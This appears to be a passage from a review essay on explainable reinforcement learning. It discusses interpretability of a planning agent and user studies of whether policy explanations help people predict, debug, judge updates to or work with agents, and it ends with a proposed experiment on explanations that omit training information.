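In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found that individual channels of its memory hold the planned paths, with separate channels for each direction. If the "right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. The connections between channels extend a path by one square at a time, so they encode where each move leads, which is part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase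 its last few steps, and another path can then replace it.

Clearing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. Strengthening the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 also improved the agent, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares but could then solve a 40 by 40 level. Attempts to interpret 21 of the channels failed, and most of the analysis was done on one network, although the main findings held in four others.

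Someone who had only this agent's training record could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it doesn't plan, because the record would show an algorithm that learns without a model of its environment.

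## Testing whether users understand the policy

Bush and colleagues had to look inside a network to find out whether it plans, but customers and warehouse engineers usually get only an explanation. It takes an experiment to show what they learn from it, and most papers that propose an explanation method don't report one. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, or 23%. An earlier survey by Milani and colleagues found them in 16 of 74 papers, or 22%.

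For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a much lower figure of 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers). But that count began with a search for terms such as "user experiments", which only 253 papers contained, so it may have missed studies described in other words, and the two percentages aren't really comparable.

A user study may not test understanding. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) showed 12 people two explanations and asked whether each made sense. Nine said yes to each. This suggests the text was readable, but people can still misunderstand the agent after reading a readable explanation.

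### Four measures that can disagree

User studies of policies mostly measure one or more of four things. Each row of this table gives a question about the delivery robot and a way to answer it well without understanding much else.

| Measure | Question for the participant | How to do well without the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Did the explanation help you? | Believe a fluent but false reason |
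| Prediction of the next action | Which route will the robot take? | Answer "corridor" every time |
| Identification of the goal | What is the robot trying to achieve? | Know that it wants punctual, intact parcels, but not what it expects on each route |
| Decisions about reliance | Should the robot carry your vase? | Never send glass by robot |

A customer who correctly predicts the corridor every time may still send a vase they should have kept at home, because that decision depends on how often parcels break. Knowing a policy's goal isn't enough to predict its actions either. An observer knew that the medical AI's goal was healthy patients but couldn't work out which treatment it would choose for patients on the new drug. Satisfaction is the easiest of the four to measure. In Khan and colleagues' course-advising study, for example, students reported whether they could understand an explanation.

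Good evidence that these measures can disagree comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat exceeded a certain share of the nutrients. The AI supported each judgement with four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement. In another, 102 people made the judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

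People who had to predict the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar meals (62%), while people who had to decide for themselves preferred ingredient lists (63%). But when the AI's advice was wrong, people deciding for themselves answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists, so they preferred the explanation that made the AI's mistakes harder to catch. The prediction experiment did not show this difference. Accuracy there was 64% with both types of explanation, and about 40% with both when the explanation contained an error.

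Overall, explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 68% with advice alone to 74%. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by always agreeing with it.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to study an explanation when making a prediction but can skip it when making a decision. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, 8 preferred explanations that showed similar meals, the same preference as in the prediction experiment. The sample is very small, and judging a photograph of a meal is simpler than following a sequence of actions. Still, a busy engineer has at least as much reason to skip an explanation as the people in this study did.

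*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) explained game-playing agents by altering pictures of the game so that the agent would have acted differently. The pictures helped people identify what the agents prioritized. Participants scored 50% of the maximum, compared with 37% in an earlier study that used other explanations. But the pictures didn't help them choose the right agent for a given task, and participants were dissatisfied with them as explanations.

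The measures can also agree. In the second of the two studies by Boggess and colleagues, better predictions came with higher ratings, even though the explanations were more complex. *CausalXRL* (2026) also reports high ratings and more correct answers, although it describes its evidence as exploratory. A researcher can't know in advance which of these patterns a new method will follow.

### Can users tell what an agent is trying to do?

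A developer who is debugging an agent may want to know whether it is pursuing the intended goal. Towers and colleagues, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, turned this into a test with a known answer. They used Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing an energy pill. They trained four agents with the same algorithm but different rewards:

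- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Hunt ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill and each ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every step alive.

The last goal is irrational for a human player, and the researchers included it because a debugging method should reveal strange goals as well as sensible ones.

Each of the 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant chose that agent's goal from the list of four. The first type was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. The second described the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, using the method of splitting future rewards by time. The third stated the agent's next action in words, and the fourth was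 a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the action.

Participants also gave their confidence in each answer and rated from 1 to 5 how well they had understood each type of explanation. The second and third columns of numbers combine the "confident" and "very confident" answers.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Understanding |
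|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training episode | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With 400 answers for each explanation, guessing alone would usually score between 21% and 29%, so there is no good evidence that saliency maps or descriptions of the next action helped. Only the videos led to results clearly above chance for every goal.

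With the videos, people recognized the ghost hunter 69.3% of the time but the dot eater only 40.5%. More of them mistook the dot eater for a ghost hunter (46) than identified it correctly (41). An agent that eats dots also eats energy pills along the way, so a short clip can fit either goal.

The descriptions of expected rewards worked mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign alone. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%.

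Descriptions of the next action seemed to help people identify the survivor, with 46.5% answering correctly. However, people chose "survive" for 36% of all questions with this explanation, including about a third of those where it was the wrong answer. Much of the apparent success therefore came from a tendency to assume that an agent's goal is to stay alive.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. A saliency map can show that a ghost influenced the action, but the viewer still has to guess whether the agent was chasing it, avoiding it or trying to run into it.

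People were also overconfident. They were confident in more than half of their answers about the next action, but only 28% of those answers were right. Of the 48 answers they marked "very confident," 21% were right. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for the videos.

For most of the explanations, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people felt they had understood them and how accurately they answered questions. Part of this could be measurement error, because each method had only four questions and someone guessing would get two or more right 26% of the time, which would hide a modest correlation. The comparison between methods doesn't have this problem. People rated descriptions of the next action almost as highly as the videos, although their accuracy with the descriptions was little more than half as high. They rated the expected rewards lowest, even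 though that method came second in accuracy.

The two explanations that did best could not be produced from the finished policy alone. The videos came from training, and the list of expected rewards required an agent trained to produce one. But these were also the only two explanations that showed what might happen next, which probably matters more. A clip of the finished policy continuing from the current moment might have worked as well as an old training episode.

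The study has other limits, some of which the researchers point out. It covers one game and had no attention checks after the opening questions. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how well people would do by just looking at the game and making the obvious assumptions. The agents sometimes played badly, too. If an agent whose goal is to eat dots blunders into a ghost, an accurate explanation of that moment may look like evidence that it wanted to lose a life, and the researchers would score that answer as wrong. On the other hand, participants had a list of four goals, which made the task much easier than real debugging, where nobody supplies the list and a great many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

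### The same policy as a tree, a text and a program

People may misunderstand an explanation because of its content or only because of its form. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) separated these causes by presenting the same policy in four ways. The policy controlled a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and was a small decision tree, so none of the four versions was an approximation. Each of the 231 participants saw one version: the tree, a text generated from it, a simplified and better laid-out text, or a program made of if-else statements.

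Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, then saw four short clips and predicted what the car would do next in each, choosing from five options. They answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them. The main score combines accuracy with confidence:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is the participant's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the explanation. The score can rise without any new correct answers, so it helps that the paper also reports plain counts. For example, someone who gets all four questions right both times, but whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 1, scores 4 − 2.4 = 1.6.

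Trees did better than text on both measures. In the regression estimates, people answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the basic text. On the combined score, the tree was 2.5 points ahead of the simplified text, and the program was 1.4 points ahead of it. Yet people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program hardest to use, and their trust didn't differ significantly between formats.

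On prediction scores, the simplified text compared more favorably with the tree and the program among people with little computing experience than among those with more. The estimated shift relative to the tree was about 2.2 points, nearly as large as the tree's overall advantage, so trees may not help less experienced people much. Only 46 participants reported any computing experience, and they rated their own level, so the size of this effect is uncertain. People with more experience also had a weaker preference for text over programs.

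The opening video separately affected participants' attitudes towards the agent. Half of the participants saw the car reach a finish line and half saw it crash, although the same policy was driving. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent, but rated it no less useful or easy to use, and their prediction scores were no lower. Attitude ratings can therefore change because of what happens in one video, even when people understand the policy equally well.

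### Noticing that an update made the agent worse

Predicting what an agent will do is still some way from deciding whether to use it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested a decision that comes up whenever an agent learns from feedback, which is whether to keep the new version. In formal terms, the user has to judge whether

$$V^H(\pi_{t+1})>V^H(\pi_t)$$

where $V^H$ is a policy's value by the user's own preferences, $\pi_t$ is the old policy and $\pi_{t+1}$ the new one.

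The agent moved around a grid, collecting blue and green balls for points and avoiding red balls and lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it act and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then offered a replacement from a small set of ready-made policies, choosing the one that agreed most with the corrections so far. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. A control group got each update automatically, and the others accepted or rejected it after seeing both policies side by side on one of three boards:

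- the board on which they had given feedback
- a random board
- the board on which the two policies' scores differed most

The analysis covers 280 people. When an update had made the agent worse over a set of 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had given feedback on. The second group did worse than chance because the corrected mistake had often disappeared from their board while new mistakes appeared elsewhere. They were better at judging the update on that one board. When it had improved the agent there, they were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the first group.

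Satisfaction ratings were nearly the same despite this difference, averaging 4.98 on a seven-point scale for the feedback board and 4.90 for the board with the largest difference. People also rated the feedback board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. It did show this, but the information didn't help them decide.

At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the agent play. Those who had seen the largest differences delegated most often, although the lead was statistically clear only over the random-board group. Within that group, people who delegated also had better agents than people who didn't, so they seem to have trusted the agent for good reason. (For the judgements of updates, the reported test statistics are too large to come from one result per person, so the analysis probably treated repeated choices by the same person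 as independent. This makes the p-values too small, but a gap of 30 percentage points is hard to dismiss.)

The demonstrations didn't depend on how the two policies were produced, so this is a success for an explanation that ignores the planner. But finding the board with the largest difference in score requires knowing what the user values, and a system with that information could calculate which policy was better and tell the user. In practice, developers ask for feedback because they don't know the user's preferences, so they would have to pick boards by a rougher measure, such as how often the two policies choose different actions.

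### Working beside the agent

If explanations help people coordinate with an agent, the team should do better at its task. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested this in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where a person and an agent prepare soup together. One part of the agent's policy picks a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The explanations gave the chosen subtask, which came directly from the policy and did not have to be inferred.

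In a pilot test, constant announcements overwhelmed people. The final version made them only when coordination mattered, for example when the person was blocking the agent's path, and never more than once in six seconds. Of 38 participants, 14 played without explanations, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them.

Teams without explanations scored 125 on average, and teams with them scored 114. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.136), and the researchers note that their study was too small to detect an effect of this size. Still, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points worse with explanations to 4 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely for similar players. Nearly all the players were experienced gamers, who may have been able to see what the agent was doing without explanations.

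People who heard explanations improved by 11.2 points per session, those who read them by 8.0 and those who got none by 5.4. The researchers suggest that explanations may speed up learning. But the difference in improvement wasn't significant either, and faster improvement can also result from a worse start, perhaps because the announcements were distracting at first.

Several people in the text group didn't notice the explanations until later sessions. The agent also sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, so an announcement could become wrong two seconds after the player heard it.

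*ACTER* (2024) showed people simulated car crashes with counterfactual explanations, which identified earlier actions that could have prevented the crashes. In later crashes without explanations, participants picked the right action to change 42.59% of the time, compared with 42.22% for people trained on explanations that didn't offer usable changes. The paper concludes that counterfactual explanations don't help non-experts diagnose and correct failures. But these figures compare two kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether people would have done equally well with none.

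### Questions with a correct answer

Gyevnar and Towers, in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. They call an explanation's ability to change human behaviour its actionability, and collect measures for two uses, debugging and teamwork.

| Use | Measure | Main drawback |
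|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predict the agent's next action or actions | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Debugging | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Needs several trained agents with different rewards |
| Debugging | Predict the agent's next sub-goal | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Debugging | Find a change to the situation that would alter the action | The smallest such change is expensive to verify |
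| Teamwork | The team's score | Can be high without any explanation |
| Teamwork | How often teammates get in each other's way | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Very noisy |

The choice of measure also limits which explanations a researcher can test. An explanation that states the next action would give away the answer in a prediction test, as would one that states the goal in a goal test. Gyevnar and Towers recommend always including a group that gets no explanation or only a plain description of the next action. By that standard, the next-action description in the goal-identification study was closer to a baseline than to a competing explanation method.

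Explanations can also change users' behaviour for the worse. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much after misleading but highly actionable explanations as after truthful ones. A study of reliance therefore needs cases where relying on the agent is a mistake, as Solomon and colleagues' study had. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration" task in which people watch clips of an agent and rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. These ratings can show whether trust rises or falls, but measuring calibration also requires knowing whether the agent deserves that trust.

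The debugging measures share a more basic weakness when an explanation ignores the planner. Two robots with the same policy will take the same next action in every situation, and the same changes to the situation will alter that action. If they also have the same rewards, they have the same goal. Participants could therefore get full marks on all of these tests without knowing whether the robot had calculated its route, copied it from a table or learned it from unusual parcels.

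### A test for missing planner information

To test whether people notice this gap, a study needs two agents that act alike in everything participants see, but for different reasons, and later act differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) is a partial precedent. It asked non-experts to identify which of two agents playing Space Invaders was flawed. But its participants could also watch how the agents behaved, and in the study needed here, watching them must not help participants tell the agents apart.

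The two delivery robots with different training meet this requirement. Both take the corridor, but only the robot trained under normal conditions expects parcels to break there. Suppose each robot keeps separate values for punctuality and damage, so it can adjust its choice when a penalty changes. If the company raises the penalty for a broken parcel from 10 to 25, the robot trained under normal conditions will switch to the street, while the one trained on padded parcels will stay with the corridor.

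Every participant would watch the same recorded trips for both robots and learn that each robot adjusts its route using what it learned in training. They would then join one of four groups:

1. **No explanation:** only the recorded trips.
2. **Policy and site:** an explanation computed from the policy and an accurate model of the site, with identical wording for both robots.
3. **Policy, site and training:** the same explanation, plus what each robot expects to happen on each route.
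4. **Policy, site and padding:** the same explanation, plus equally long but irrelevant facts about each robot, such as its battery type.

The fourth group is there because a longer explanation might change people's answers whatever it contained.

After reading, participants would answer some questions that the site explanation settles, such as how many parcels break in the corridor. Then they would learn about the new penalty and predict each robot's route. The options would be "corridor", "street" and "I can't tell from what I know". For everyone outside the third group, "I can't tell" is the right answer. To make sure that people don't get credit for choosing it all the time, the researcher can score each group that saw the site explanation by

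$$N=\Pr(\text{can't tell}\mid\text{unanswerable})-\Pr(\text{can't tell}\mid\text{answerable})$$

A group scores 1 if it recognizes exactly which questions its explanation leaves open, and 0 if it is equally confident about every question.

Participants should also make a decision with money at stake. They could let each robot choose its own route, or pay a fee of 0.2 per trip to send it by the street. These are the values on the real site, where 20% of parcels in the corridor still break:

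| Choice after the new penalty | Normal training | Padded parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the route to the robot | 4.75 | 4 |
| Pay to fix the street | 4.55 | 4.55 |

Someone who assumes that both robots will adapt leaves both alone and averages 4.375 per trip. Someone who realizes that they can't tell the robots apart can pay for both and get 4.55. Someone with the training information pays only for the second robot and averages 4.65. In this example, realizing that information is missing adds 0.175 per trip, which is more than half of the total benefit, and having the information adds another 0.1.

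The researcher can check the materials by also requiring people to guess which robot will switch. Everyone outside the third group should be right half the time, because their materials are the same for both robots. A higher figure would mean that the materials gave away the answer. To detect a rise in "I can't tell" answers from 40% to 60% with the usual 80% power, the researcher would need about 95 people per group, several times as many as in the kitchen study.

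A second pair of agents would help interpret a failure. One plant-watering robot could follow a timer and the other a soil sensor, and participants would see only days when the timer runs out and the soil is also dry. These robots have different policies, so an explainer could tell them apart without access to the planner. If participants fail with both pairs, the problem lies in the choice of cases or the wording. If they fail only with the delivery robots, the missing training information is the more likely cause.

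*Grounding Insight* (2026) gives some reason to expect them to fail. It examined 816 statements in which observers tried to make sense of how agents learn, and found that people tend to equate visible success with learning. Both delivery robots do equally well on the recorded trips, so many participants will probably assume that both learned the same thing and that both will switch. If people who read the accurate site explanation choose "I can't tell" less often than people who read nothing, reading true facts about the corridor will have made them more certain about something those facts don't settle.
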